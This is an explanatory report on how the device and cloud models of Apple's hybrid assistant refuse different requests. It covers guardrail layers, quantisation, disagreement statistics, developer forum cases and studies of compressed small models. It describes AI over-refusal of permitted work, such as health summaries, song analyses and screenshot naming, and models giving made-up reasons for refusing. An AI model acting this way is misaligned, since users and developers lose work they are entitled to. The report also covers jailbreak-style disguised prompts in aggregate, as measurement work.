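# Inconsistent safety behaviour between the device and cloud models of a hybrid AI assistant

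## How a hybrid assistant divides its work, and how its two models can disagree

A hybrid AI assistant answers some requests with a small language model on the user's phone or computer (the device model) and others with a larger model in a data centre (the server model). Each place where a request can be answered is called a tier, and the component that picks the tier is called the router. Vendors combine the two models because a device model needs no network connection and keeps the user's data on the device, while a server model can handle longer and harder tasks.

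Both models refuse some requests, but not always the same ones. A person can ask a question and get an answer, then repeat it word for word and get a refusal because the other model handled it the second time. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in Apple's operating systems, is susceptible to this problem. Apple has published a fair amount about its components, and outside researchers have reverse-engineered some of the rest.

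### The path of a request

Suppose a user selects a letter about her blood-sugar readings and taps Summarise. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, worked out what happens next by reverse-engineering macOS 15.5 and iOS 26.2. One background process receives the request, whichever app it came from. Another, the model manager, determines whether the request needs a server. If it does, a third process encrypts the request and sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI requests, which is designed not to store user data or let Apple see it. The phone does not show the user whether the request was handled on the device or on a server. Dittmar and colleagues also found no setting that restricts Apple Intelligence to on-device models.

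In tests on macOS 15.4, the work was divided by type of task. Proofreading and changes of tone ran on the device, while summaries, lists, tables and free-form instructions went to the server. So the device model reads a letter if the user taps Proofread, and the server model reads it if the user taps Summarise. In Apple's Mail app, the device model wrote the short automatic preview and the server model wrote the summary that a user asks for, so both could process the same email.

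That analysis predates the models Apple announced in June 2026. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a new layer, the System Orchestrator, which coordinates the flow of data between the device's search index, the contents of the screen and the actions available in apps. Requests too complex for the phone still go to Private Cloud Compute. Apple likewise tells developers that its system features send complex tasks to its servers. Neither account explains how the software judges complexity. Academic designs are more explicit. The router in *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation for Efficient LLM Routing* (Zhang, Mehradfar and colleagues, 2025) routes requests according to the models' uncertainty, though its tests covered answer quality and included no safety prompts.

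Apple lists five models in its 2026 overview, all of which it built in collaboration with Google. A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it learns in training.

| Model | Where it runs | Chips | Apple's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Device | Apple | General model with 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Device, on the most capable hardware only | Apple | 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time; voices and dictation |
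| AFM 3 Cloud | Private Cloud Compute | Apple | General server model |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Image generation and editing |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Private Cloud Compute in Google Cloud | NVIDIA | Complex reasoning and use of tools |

The last row is a new kind of arrangement, because until 2026 Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* presents the move to Google's data centres as a first, with Apple keeping control of the software. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, calls the result a three-tier architecture. Sullivan says Cloud Pro was built for Apple hardware, but Apple's own page, which is the better authority, puts it on NVIDIA chips. Apple's overview gives no sizes for the server models. Sullivan relays a Bloomberg report that the largest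 derives from a version of Google's Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, which would make it about 400 times the size of AFM 3 Core.

With this many models, more than one pair can disagree. Two phones of different ages may run different device models. Features also move between tiers. Dittmar and colleagues found that image generation and Genmoji, Apple's custom emoji, ran on the device, but in the 2026 overview a server model handles both. If the assistant now refuses a Genmoji request that used to work, the move may be the cause.

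Outside Apple's own features, an app's developer can write the router. Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) introduces a way for apps to call the server model as well as the device model, and to switch between them within one conversation. Its demonstration app has the device model describe photographs of origami, then hands the whole conversation to the server model for project ideas. In a developer's log in the forum thread *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel?*, the server model stopped serving after heavy use, stayed blocked for at least 41 minutes and had recovered by the twentieth hour. An app that falls back on the device model during such a gap switches models because of a usage limit, regardless of what the user asked.

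### Where a refusal can arise

"The assistant refused" can describe several different events. A guardrail is a separate filter that checks a request or an answer and can block it, whatever the main model would do. A model refusal is one that the main model writes itself, as a result of its training. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) sets out the order for apps that use the device model:

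1. The app supplies instructions, which tell the model how to behave and take precedence over what the user types.
2. An input guardrail checks the instructions, the user's prompt and any calls to outside tools.
3. The model writes an answer, or declines to.
4. An output guardrail checks what the model wrote.
5. The app applies measures of its own, such as a list of forbidden words.

Apple compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. But a single layer is enough to stop a harmless request, so wrongful refusals add up across layers. If three layers each wrongly stop 2% of harmless requests, and do so independently, almost 6% of harmless requests are refused.

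Developers' reports can distinguish the layers because the software returns a different error for each. In the forum thread *Foundation Models*, the maker of a health app says that prompts summarising a user's own glucose and menstrual-cycle data worked on iOS 26 but failed on the second beta of iOS 27, on the same device and with the same code. The error was a model refusal, and relaxing the guardrail changed nothing. In an earlier thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple engineer had warned that developers can turn the guardrails off for some tasks but the model may still refuse.

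The guardrail can also block a request that the model itself would answer. The developer of a snooker app reports, in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, that the default filter stopped the request "Tell me about Judd Trump", which names a professional player. With the relaxed setting, the device model answered in plain text. When the app asked for the same facts as structured data, to which the relaxed setting does not apply, the request was blocked again. These are single reports on beta software, so they show that the layers act separately but not how common such failures are.

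An update can make one safety layer less strict and another stricter. Apple says it adjusted the guardrails in iOS 26.4 to reduce false positives. After the same update, a developer in the thread *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update* reported that refusals rose from near zero to roughly 30% of requests. The developer blames a safety classifier, but the error in the thread's first post includes an apology written by the model, which suggests that the model itself refused.

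The two tiers may differ at any of these layers. Public evidence shows that both have a filter at the input guardrail. One developer's log, in *Rate limit from SensitiveContentAnalysisML never lifts when using PCC*, shows a text-safety component returning its own error during requests to the server model. It is unclear from the log whether this is the same filter that guards the device model, with the same threshold.

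The model itself is the more likely source of difference. A small model can hold less of the world knowledge that is often needed to judge a request. It may treat "glucose" or "progesterone" as a warning sign where a larger model would recognise an ordinary summary. It may also miss the purpose of a harmful request that avoids the obvious words. The server model can also reason before it replies, which gives it a chance to revise an initial decision to refuse or comply. This explanation is plausible, but Apple has not published refusal rates for the two models on the same requests.

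Compression may add to the gap. Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, so that it fits in a device's memory. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 3 billion weights takes up 6 gigabytes; at 4 bits it takes up 1.5. But the weights have to be rounded, since 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values. Apple uses quantisation-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it. In its overview, Apple reports that accuracy stayed high but does not give the number of bits. Even with high average accuracy, responses could still change in borderline cases, where a small shift in the model's output is enough to turn an answer into a refusal.

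Even if both tiers use the same output guardrail, their behaviour can differ because the guardrail checks different text. The server model may write a detailed answer that triggers it, while the device model writes a vague one that passes. The new framework also lets a developer give each mode of an app its own model and instructions, so a sentence about handling distressed users may reach only one of the models.

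### Kinds of disagreement, and who bears them

In the clearest kind of disagreement, one model fulfils a request that the other refuses. In the thread *Shortcuts & On-Device Apple Intelligence*, for example, a user asks for a short description of a screenshot. The server model provides one, but the device model declines on ethical grounds.

In a second kind of disagreement, one model hedges and the other answers plainly. A model hedges when it complies only in part, or gives warnings and referrals instead of substance. For example, when asked for the highest safe daily dose of a common painkiller, one model might give the figure, while the other, without refusing outright, might only tell the user to see a pharmacist.

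Two refusals can also differ in the help that comes with them. If someone in despair writes to the assistant, one model might decline to continue and give the number of a crisis line, while a guardrail on the other tier returns only an error. *Improved Guardrails Error Handling* describes an app in which a guardrail error keeps users from seeing such help. The app uses the language model to check whether a user seems to be in deep distress, so that it can show a banner with crisis resources. Often the guardrail blocks the distressing text, the app gets no reply, and the banner does not appear.

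Either model can be the stricter one, and in the screenshot case it was the device model. A later comment in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* reports frequent guardrail errors from Private Cloud Compute on harmless analysis of songs. The server side therefore also over-refuses, meaning that it refuses requests the vendor's own policy allows. The comment gives no device result for the same songs, so it does not show a disagreement. The server model would be rightly stricter when it detects a danger that the device model misses.

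When the stricter tier is wrong, a user with a legitimate question gets no answer, but when the laxer tier is wrong, someone gets harmful instructions or bad medical advice, and the person harmed may be someone other than the user. Both errors cause trouble for developers, because they cannot tell their users what the app will do. The snooker developer could not get round the block by renaming the player.

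### Counting disagreements

Vendors and researchers usually report a refusal rate for each model. Two such rates cannot show whether the models agree. For that, a tester has to send the same requests to both tiers and sort each request into one of four cells:

| | Server model complies | Server model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Device model complies** | a | b |
| **Device model refuses** | c | d |

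Paired disagreement is the share of identical requests on which one tier refuses and the other complies:

paired disagreement = (b + c) / (a + b + c + d)

The device model's refusal rate is (c + d) divided by the same total, and the server model's is (b + d) divided by that total. Since d appears in both, the rates are equal whenever b equals c, however large b and c are.

Suppose that, out of 100 requests, both tiers refuse 80, the device model alone refuses 10, and the server model alone refuses another 10 (a = 0, b = 10, c = 10, d = 80). Each tier then refuses 90% of requests, but the two disagree on 20, and there are no requests that both answer. A user who can try both tiers gets 20 answers, compared with 10 from either tier alone.

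In this example, 20 is the maximum possible number of disagreements, because each tier answers only 10 requests. Two models that each refused 90% of requests at random would disagree on about 18. The 80% agreement is therefore slightly below the roughly 82% expected by chance. If each tier refused half of the requests, they could disagree on anywhere from zero to 100% of them.

The table does not show which tier is right. When the tiers disagree, the refusing tier is wrong if the policy allows the request, and the complying tier is wrong if the policy forbids it. A tester therefore needs separate tables for allowed and forbidden requests, and also has to decide beforehand how to classify hedged answers. When both tiers refuse, the request is counted in cell d even if only one refusal included a crisis line number.

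### Why one run is not enough

A language model normally picks each word at random, favouring the more likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. The same request can therefore be refused on one run and answered on the next. Apple tells developers that language models are "inherently non-deterministic". The developer who saw refusals rise to 30% after iOS 26.4 found that about 80% of them disappeared on a retry at a slightly different temperature, and the comment about song analysis describes server errors that came and went across identical requests. Both are individual reports, and in the first, the temperature changed between tries. By contrast, Dittmar and colleagues repeated selected benchmark questions on Apple's server model over about three months and got the same results. Variation probably matters most for borderline requests, where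 the tiers are also most likely to disagree.

Suppose the device model refuses a certain request with probability p and the server model refuses it with probability q. If the runs are independent, running each model once produces a disagreement with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). When p and q are both one half, this probability is 50%, even though the two models behave identically. A tester who ran each model once per request would report a large inconsistency between the models, when all of it came from each model's own run-to-run variation.

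Repeated runs of the same request separate random variation from a difference between the tiers. If the device model refuses with probability p and the server model with probability q, two runs of the device model disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the server model with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these from the probability that the two tiers disagree leaves (p − q)², which is zero when the models refuse equally often. For a request that the device model refuses 60% of the time and the server model 40%, single runs of the two models disagree in 52% of cases. Two runs of the same model disagree in 48%, so only 4 percentage points reflect a difference between the tiers. For a request that one tier always refuses and the other never does, all of the disagreement reflects a difference between the tiers.

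The usual way to check whether one tier is stricter overall is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the requests on which the tiers disagree. If neither tier were stricter, the numbers of disagreements in each direction, b and c, should differ only by chance. The test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the conventional 5% level.

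In the example above, b and c are both 10, so the statistic is zero and the 20 disagreements give no sign that either tier is stricter. If the device model alone refuses 16 requests and the server model alone refuses 4, paired disagreement is still 20%, but the statistic is 7.2. An exact calculation gives about a 1.2% chance of a split at least this uneven if neither model were stricter. The device model is the stricter one on that set. The test requires one outcome per tier for each request, so five runs of one request do not count as five requests. A tester with repeated runs can fill in the table with each tier's majority outcome for each request, or skip the table and compare the two tiers' shares of refusals request by request.

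## Apple users' reports of refusals from the device model

Most public evidence about refusals by Apple's device model comes from individual posts on Apple's support and developer forums. These reports are unreplicated, and people tend to post when something breaks, so the posts can't be used to estimate a refusal rate. They are still useful when the poster recorded the prompt, software version and error, because those details can support or weaken an explanation for the refusal.

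### A screenshot the device model would not describe

On 31 May 2026 a Mac user asked for help with a workflow in Shortcuts, Apple's automation app. The workflow takes each new screenshot, asks Apple Intelligence to describe it in three to six words, and renames the file with the answer. On macOS 26.5, it worked when the user chose the Private Cloud Compute model. The device model instead replied that it was "designed to follow ethical guidelines and community rules", and that these stopped it from helping with harmful, inappropriate or offensive requests. The user asks what could be so offensive about the screenshots in the post, *Shortcuts & On-Device Apple Intelligence*. One other user replied, but Apple did not.

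The reply reads as a safety judgement about the picture, but the device model probably never processed it. Jason Snell tried the same Shortcuts action in June 2025 for Six Colors' *Experimenting with Apple's AI models inside Shortcuts*, and sent his images to Private Cloud Compute because the device model did not accept them. The iOS 26 review in MacStories' *Foundation Models, Apps, and Shortcuts* also found that the device model had no vision features. Apple did not announce image input for the device model until June 2026, as part of the iOS 27 generation of its software. In one of Apple's demonstrations, a presenter performed a task similar to the user's, asking a new command-line tool to name a picture called IMG_1234 after its contents. The tool can call either model, and the presenter did not say which one answered.

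Nobody has established what Shortcuts passed to the device model in place of the image. It may have been a file name, some text or nothing. A file name or text could in principle trigger a real safety refusal, but the user mentions nothing unusual in the screenshots and complains about screenshots in general, not one picture.

A misread instruction is harder to rule out. The prompt also contains rules about title case and acronyms, and lists three things the model must leave out. A small model might mistake these prohibitions for a sign that the request itself is forbidden. Wording alone can make a difference. A developer in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* worked around a problem in a mail app by asking for a summary of "the text" instead of "the content".

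A few simple tests would help tell these explanations apart. The user could keep the formatting rules but replace the image with a typed description. If the device model then answered, the rules would not be the problem. The user could also send the image without the rules, or run the unchanged workflow on macOS 27, where the device model accepts images. No one in the thread reports trying any of these tests. On the available evidence, the device model's lack of image input best explains the refusal.

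If the device model lacks a feature that the server model has, its failure to do the task can look like a safety refusal. Recording it as one would count a missing feature as a difference in safety behaviour, so a tester needs to check that both models can do the task before comparing refusals.

### Inability presented as refusal

A model that cannot do a task might return a message that it can't, an invented answer, or the wording it learned for unsafe requests. In the screenshot workflow, an invented description would have been worse than the refusal in one respect, because the user might not have noticed the wrong file name. But the refusal arrived as ordinary text, so unless the workflow checked for refusals, the next step would have used the apology as the file name.

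Apple has confirmed a malfunction that produced similar wording. In *Foundation Models are broken in iOS 27 Beta*, a developer on beta 4 describes a device model that looked for tools that did not exist, even when asked only for a paragraph about a unicorn. In longer conversations it replied, "I cannot write content or generate text." An Apple employee called this a known model issue. As a workaround, Apple suggested asking for structured data or telling the model not to call tools. It also asked affected developers for their exact device and chip to identify the faulty model.

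Missing knowledge can also lead to a refusal. One user asked Apple's model to explain how the Foundation Models framework, which apps use to call the model, works. The model replied that it could not take part in the conversation because the details were not public, although Apple had presented the framework in 2025. According to the thread, *Can FoundationModels Chat be used to explain 2025-2026 Foundation Models features*, the model's knowledge ends in 2024.

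The reason a model gives for refusing is poor evidence of the cause. In the screenshot thread, the only person who replied suggested asking the device model which rule the picture had broken. An Apple engineer had already warned against relying on such answers in another discussion, *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*. Hunter, who makes a news app, had instructed the model to explain its refusals. The engineer replied that the explanations might offer clues, but that developers should not treat them as accurate error messages, because the model generates them probabilistically.

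Larger models also give unreliable explanations for refusing. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked language models for flyers criticising political leaders. Some models refused to criticise Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote the flyer when asked about Donald Trump or King Charles III. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) concludes that such explanations do not reliably account for a model's behaviour. The mention of "community rules" in the screenshot therefore does not show that Apple has such a rule or that the model applied one.

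Guardrail error messages can also mislead. In *Safety Guardrail errors for tiny prompt (dropped into large app)*, a developer asked for a short story about a talking cat and got an error saying the safety guardrail was triggered "after consecutive failures during streaming". The same prompt code had worked in a fresh project. Azish (2026) claims in *Fixing guardrailViolation in Foundation Models* that the framework can also report a guardrail violation when the model's files are missing or the language setting is wrong. A fault of this kind would explain the cat story error better than a safety judgement would, although the claim comes from one developer's guide, not Apple documentation.

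### A health app that stopped working on iOS 27

The health app had worked since early 2026 before its glucose and menstrual-cycle summaries failed on the second beta of iOS 27. In *Apple's PCC + Foundation Models*, Apple told another developer that the framework then had access only to the device model and never used Private Cloud Compute. The case therefore compares an older device model with a newer one.

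The developer wanted to know whether a guardrail or the model itself had stopped the summaries. On iOS 26 each produces its own error, so an app can treat them differently. In Mozilla's code for Firefox on iOS, which can be browsed on Searchfox, the page summariser classifies a guardrail violation as "safety blocked" but a model refusal as an unknown error. Some early testers saw only an error number. In *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, an Apple engineer explained that code 2 meant a guardrail violation.

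However, a refusal does not always produce an error. The engineer who answered Hunter said that apps can catch refusals only when they use guided generation, in which the model fills in a data structure that the app defines. When an app asks for plain text, the model's apology comes back as ordinary text, which software cannot always distinguish from an answer. The refusal in the screenshot was returned this way.

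In the thread about the health app, *Foundation Models*, the developer gives two reasons for blaming the model. The error was a LanguageModelError with the message "The model refused to answer", not the older guardrail error. The summaries also still failed after the developer switched on Apple's permissive guardrail setting. That setting relaxes the filter for apps that transform existing text, for example by summarising it, but it does not retrain the model, so it cannot help when the model itself refuses.

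Hunter had run into this limit in 2025. With the permissive setting on, the guardrail errors stopped, but the model began refusing news stories in its written responses. It called one article unsafe because of a political figure's possible influence over the Federal Reserve, and another biased, even though the instructions asked for a neutral summary. Some of the same articles could be processed with the default guardrail and guided generation. Hunter could not predict which method would work, so much of the content had to be processed twice.

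The health developer's diagnosis is plausible, but the two tests are weaker evidence than they seem. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists LanguageModelError among the new error types for June 2026. It covers failures of any model, and other developers' posts show that it is also used for usage limits, so the absence of the older guardrail error on iOS 27 proves little. The developer also quotes the message "May contain sensitive content", which sounds more like a filter than a refusal.

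The permissive test may have left the health app's filter at its default strength, because the permissive setting has no effect on guided generation, as in the snooker app. The post does not specify which kind of output the health app requests, but under the iOS 26 rules, a catchable refusal error would suggest guided generation.

A fault in the beta software is another possible explanation. In *Sensitive Content Error When Using Foundation Models*, azamsharp used the second beta of Xcode 27, Apple's programming tool, to send the request "List all states of USA" and got an error from Apple's sensitive-content component. An Apple employee later asked whether a newer beta had fixed the problem, but got no answer. If that component was failing on a list of states, it could also have failed on glucose readings without being especially sensitive to health topics.

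The health developer suspects that words such as "progesterone", "luteal phase" and "diabetes" triggered the refusals. Having the same app summarise step counts or train times on the same beta would have tested this directly, but the post mentions no such control. Two features with different prompt structures broke while the device and code stayed the same, which makes the update the likely cause, though the post does not show which part of the update was responsible.

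Apple had not replied by 9 August 2026. One other developer had replied, describing a journaling app that worked on iOS 26 but met constant refusals on the iOS 27 beta. That reply opens with "You could reply with:", apparently left over from a chatbot's draft, so it adds little support. It is unknown whether the fault remained in the public release. At the end of October 2026, weeks after that release, the recent posts in Apple's *Foundation Models* forum included no complaint about health summaries. Apple may have fixed the fault, or the first developer may have reworded the prompts or moved to another model.

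### How separate updates make the tiers drift apart

The device model changes when the user updates the operating system. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* page lists three versions so far: one for releases 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. The server model runs on the vendor's machines, so the vendor can replace it without waiting for users to install an update. An update to either model can therefore make the two behave differently, even if they behaved alike at launch.

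Developers reported changes in refusals around several releases:

| Release | Device model | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| iOS 26 beta 3 (2025) | Pre-release | Guardrail blocks questions about the capitals of real countries; they work again in beta 4 |
| iOS 26.4 (March 2026) | Second version | Model refusals rise in several apps |
| iOS 26.5 | No new version listed | Guardrail errors on requests that had worked weeks earlier |
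| iOS 27 beta 2 | Third version, pre-release | Health summaries fail |
| iOS 27 beta 4 | Third version, pre-release | Model replies that it cannot generate text |

Such a change can be crude. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a tester reported that the beta 3 model refused to name the capital of France but answered the same question about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The tester guessed that the names of real countries had triggered a filter for political topics.

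The reports after iOS 26.4 are more consistent. Besides the developer whose refusals rose to roughly 30% of requests, another described a similar problem in *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics*. This developer's app builds dashboards of web articles around a topic. It ran well on iOS 26.3, but after the update the model apologised and declined almost every topic, including "MIT Innovation". Apple advised opening the instructions with a role, such as a newsroom expert who helps people understand articles. The developer with the 30% figure had similarly found that refusals fell when the instructions described the task as data extraction. Both remedies change how the task is framed but not its topic. This suggests that the refusals come from the model rather than the input guardrail, although the guardrail checks the instructions too.

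The 30% figure shows how quickly the device and server models could diverge. If a server model had refused none of that developer's requests before or after the update, paired disagreement would have gone from near zero to about 30% on the day a user installed iOS 26.4, with no change to the server model or Apple's policy. For a user who put off the update, the two models would still have agreed. The developer could not have measured this, because apps had no access to the server model at the time.

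A model update does not explain the complaint around iOS 26.5 as easily. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reports guardrail errors on a request that had worked a couple of weeks before, yet Apple lists no new device model between 26.4 and 27.0. If the report is right, the guardrail may change on a separate schedule from the model. An Apple engineer also told developers that locale influences the guardrails, so two people with the same phone and update could get different results if their region or language differs.

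Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* tells developers to compare old and new outputs and, if necessary, keep a different prompt for each version. It also urges them to save the old model's outputs before they lose access to it, because Apple includes the older model only as part of the beta programme. A developer who learns of a problem from customers after the public release can no longer rerun the old model on an updated phone to check what changed.

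### When the server model refuses

Complaints about Apple's guardrails also cover the cloud model. MacStories tested both models on iOS 26 and found that they frequently refused prompts containing the names of Apple products, but the review gives no prompts or counts. Hunter also found that the device model sometimes declined to summarise rumours about Apple. Neither explains the pattern, though Hunter assumed it was unintentional.

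Two reports on the public releases iOS 27.0 and macOS 27.0.1 describe harmless requests that the server model's guardrail blocked and the device model answered. The iOS report, in Apple's *Foundation Models* forum, is a fuller account of the song-analysis errors. In that report, the device model with the permissive setting answered every prompt that the server model refused. The server's output filter cut off an explanation of Elton John's "Tiny Dancer" after 167 characters. It stopped one of Elvis Presley's "In the Ghetto" after 169, while the model was describing snow on a Chicago morning. A request about "Question" by The Moody Blues failed, then succeeded 52 seconds later.

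The device model had a relaxed guardrail, a setting the server model does not offer, so the two were not compared under the same conditions. The filters alone may explain the difference.

The other report, dated 25 October 2026, concerns shipwrecks and is the most carefully tested of all these cases. Its developers were trying to extract the name, year, depth and coordinates of each wreck from Wikipedia and a dive shop's page. The server model's guardrail blocked pages about warships and wartime losses, including one about a destroyer that is now an artificial reef. To find out which filter was responsible, the developers sent the same text again with the instruction to reply only "OK". If that worked, the input had passed, so the output filter must have blocked the original answer. If it failed too, the input filter had blocked the text. By this test, the output filter stopped the fact extractions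 and the input filter stopped a set of short notes about naval wrecks.

A control request about a ship lost in a cyclone was not blocked, which suggests that the filters were reacting to war. Unlike the song errors, these blocks persisted through all 14 retries. With guided generation, four of six extraction requests went through and returned correct values, but both requests about the destroyer still failed.

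With the permissive setting on, the device model never refused the shipwreck task, but it made up facts, so the developers could not use it as a substitute. It would have ranked as the more helpful model if they had counted only refusals.

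## The same small models tested on a server and on a phone

Unlike forum posts, a controlled test can show how often two deployments of a model behave differently. In *Could Mobile AI be Exploited?* (2024, since revised), Nakka, Dani and Saxena sent the same 939 harmful prompts to three small open models, once on a server and once on a phone. The models were Google's Gemma-2B, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Together AI's RedPajama-3B. Each has between 2.5 and 2.8 billion parameters, slightly fewer than Apple's AFM 3 Core.

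The server versions used 16 bits per weight and ran on a Linux machine with an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2070 graphics card. The phone versions were 4-bit copies that ran in an Android chat app on a OnePlus 12. The prompts came from Do-Not-Answer, a public set of requests that a responsible model should decline. GPT-4 sorted the answers into six classes, and only direct compliance counted as harmful.

| Model | Harmful answers, server | Harmful answers, phone | Increase |
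|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-3B | 10 (1.1%) | 268 (28.5%) | 27.5 points |
| Gemma-2B | 60 (6.4%) | 88 (9.4%) | 3.0 points |
| Phi-2 | 230 (24.5%) | 302 (32.2%) | 7.7 points |

All three models gave more harmful answers on the phone. RedPajama-3B was the safest of them on the server, but on the phone it did almost as badly as Phi-2.

Nakka and colleagues report no significance test for these counts, but the totals give a lower bound on McNemar's statistic. The two versions of Gemma-2B can have differed on at most 148 prompts, the sum of 60 and 88. The increase was 28, so the statistic is at least 28² / 148, or 5.3. This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so even this increase, the smallest of the three, is unlikely to be due to chance.

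If only a direct harmful answer counts as complying, the totals also put bounds on how often the server and phone versions of each model disagreed on the same prompt. The range is 3% to 16% of prompts for Gemma-2B, 27% to 30% for RedPajama-3B, and 8% to 57% for Phi-2. Phi-2 may therefore have been the least consistent of the three, despite its modest increase in harmful answers.

### The privacy test

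The results on privacy were more mixed. The researchers put personal data such as passwords and passport numbers into a conversation and measured how often the model disclosed them. They did this without examples, and then with one or three examples of an assistant either protecting such data or disclosing it. Each cell gives the average leakage rate on the server, then on the phone:

| Setting | Gemma-2B | Phi-2 | RedPajama-3B |
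|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.3%, 42.0% | 64.0%, 82.9% | 0%, 82.1% |
| One protective example | 27.4%, 11.0% | 0.5%, 57.9% | 0%, 31.1% |
| Three protective examples | 0%, 0.4% | 0%, 25.6% | 0%, 35.8% |
| One disclosing example | 89.0%, 45.6% | 91.0%, 75.3% | 0%, 87.1% |
| Three disclosing examples | 92.8%, 27.8% | 97.1%, 71.0% | 0%, 57.1% |

Gemma-2B leaked less on the phone in three of the five settings. Averaged across all five, its phone version leaked 25% of the time, compared with 42% for its server version. Phi-2 also leaked less on the phone when the examples disclosed data.

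One possible explanation is that compression made Phi-2 worse at following examples, good or bad. Its leakage ranged from 0% to 97% on the server, depending on the examples, but only from 26% to 83% on the phone. A model that is less influenced by examples will look less safe when the examples are protective and safer when they are not.

### What the comparison isolates

The study compares each model with a compressed copy of itself, so it cannot show how a small model differs from a large one. The two models in a hybrid assistant usually differ in size, and often in training, as well as in numerical precision. Nakka and colleagues also left out guardrails on both the phone and the server. They argue that the two use different filtering mechanisms, so including them would have meant comparing the filters as well as the models.

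The server and phone versions ran in different software, although the paper calls quantisation the only difference between them. According to its methods appendix, the server versions ran in the benchmarks' own Python code, and the phone versions ran in MLC-LLM, a program that compresses models and runs them on many kinds of device. The appendix also states that every model used its default chat template, the set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply should begin. But two programs can have different defaults for the same model, and the appendix does not show that the final prompts matched. A chat model may continue the user's text instead of answering it if the prompt lacks the right markers.

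RedPajama-3B's server results would fit a problem of this kind. The server version gave almost no harmful answers, agreed with almost no stereotypes, and leaked no personal data, even after three examples of an assistant doing so. A very cautious model could behave this way, but so could one that rarely produced a usable answer. GPT-4's classes would not reveal the second case, because an answer that fails through lack of ability counts as harmless. The jump from 10 to 268 may therefore come partly from a server version that did not work properly. Checking this would require reading the server answers.

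A broken model can easily be mistaken for a safe one. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), one compression method turned 99.8% of Gemma-7B's answers to a set of harmful prompts into invalid output, and its rate of unsafe answers fell from 6.9% to zero. The failure is visible only because the study counts invalid answers separately.

Nakka and colleagues could have separated the effects of compression and software by also running the 4-bit copies on the server. They explain that 8-bit and 16-bit versions need more memory than a phone allows one app, but this doesn't prevent testing the 4-bit copies on a server. In a related check, Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, ran uncompressed versions of two newer models in two different programs with exactly the same input. Compliance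 differed between programs by 2.5 points for one model and 0.8 for the other, and neither difference was significant. The program seems to matter little when the input is identical, so the prompt format is the more serious doubt about the phone study.

Random sampling is a smaller concern. Both deployments ran at a temperature of 1.0, which is fairly high. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters had refusal rates on harmful requests about 1 to 4 percentage points lower when they sampled words at random than when they always took the likeliest word. The rates of harmful responses in the server and phone tests are therefore probably somewhat higher than a less random setting would have given, but sampling cannot explain a gap between the two deployments because both used it.

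### How rounding can change a refusal

A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the first few tokens largely determine whether the reply is a refusal. For a borderline request, the model can be almost equally likely to open with an apology or with an answer.

Suppose the uncompressed model gives the apology a 52% chance and the answer 48%. If it always takes the more likely opening, it refuses. Rounding the weights changes the odds slightly, to 49% and 51%, and now it complies. The same change in the odds would lower a 99% chance of refusal only to 98.9%, so the model would still refuse.

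Benchmark accuracy can miss changes in a model's answers, just as equal refusal rates can hide disagreements, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found that 8-bit copies predicted reference text almost exactly as well as the originals. But in one test, between 3% and 10% of their answers changed from harmful to harmless or the reverse, while the overall rate of harmful answers changed by at most 1.2 percentage points.

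Flips between refusal and compliance stop cancelling out when the rounding error pushes mainly in one direction. In a given compressed copy, each weight has been rounded up or down by an amount that stays the same from one request to the next. Together, these changes can make the model slightly more likely to comply, or to refuse, on many borderline requests at once.

To test this, Kaya made copies of two models and either shuffled their rounding errors or replaced them with random noise of the same size. These copies shifted in both directions, with an average change close to zero, whereas the real errors produced a clear shift in each model. When Kaya reversed the sign of every error, the estimated shift also reversed, although neither reversed copy differed significantly from its original.

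Kaya also halved the rounding error in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. The model then predicted text almost as well as the original, but its compliance rate had already fallen by 5.8 points. A developer who checked only text prediction would have missed the change. However, the shuffled errors alone produced about half of the real shift on average, so some of the change may be what any error of that size would cause.

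### Tests on newer small models

Kaya's results do not show that 4-bit models are generally less safe. The table gives the change, in percentage points, from the original model to its standard 4-bit copy. The second column comes from a stress test of refusal on 562 harmful requests, and the third from 400 requests disguised to get past a refusal. The last two columns cover harmless requests, so more refusals there mean more over-refusal.

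| Model | Harmful answers, stress test | Compliance, disguised requests | Refusals, plain harmless requests | Refusals, harmless requests in a disguised style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | −6.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | −0.4 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | +1.2 | −8.6 |

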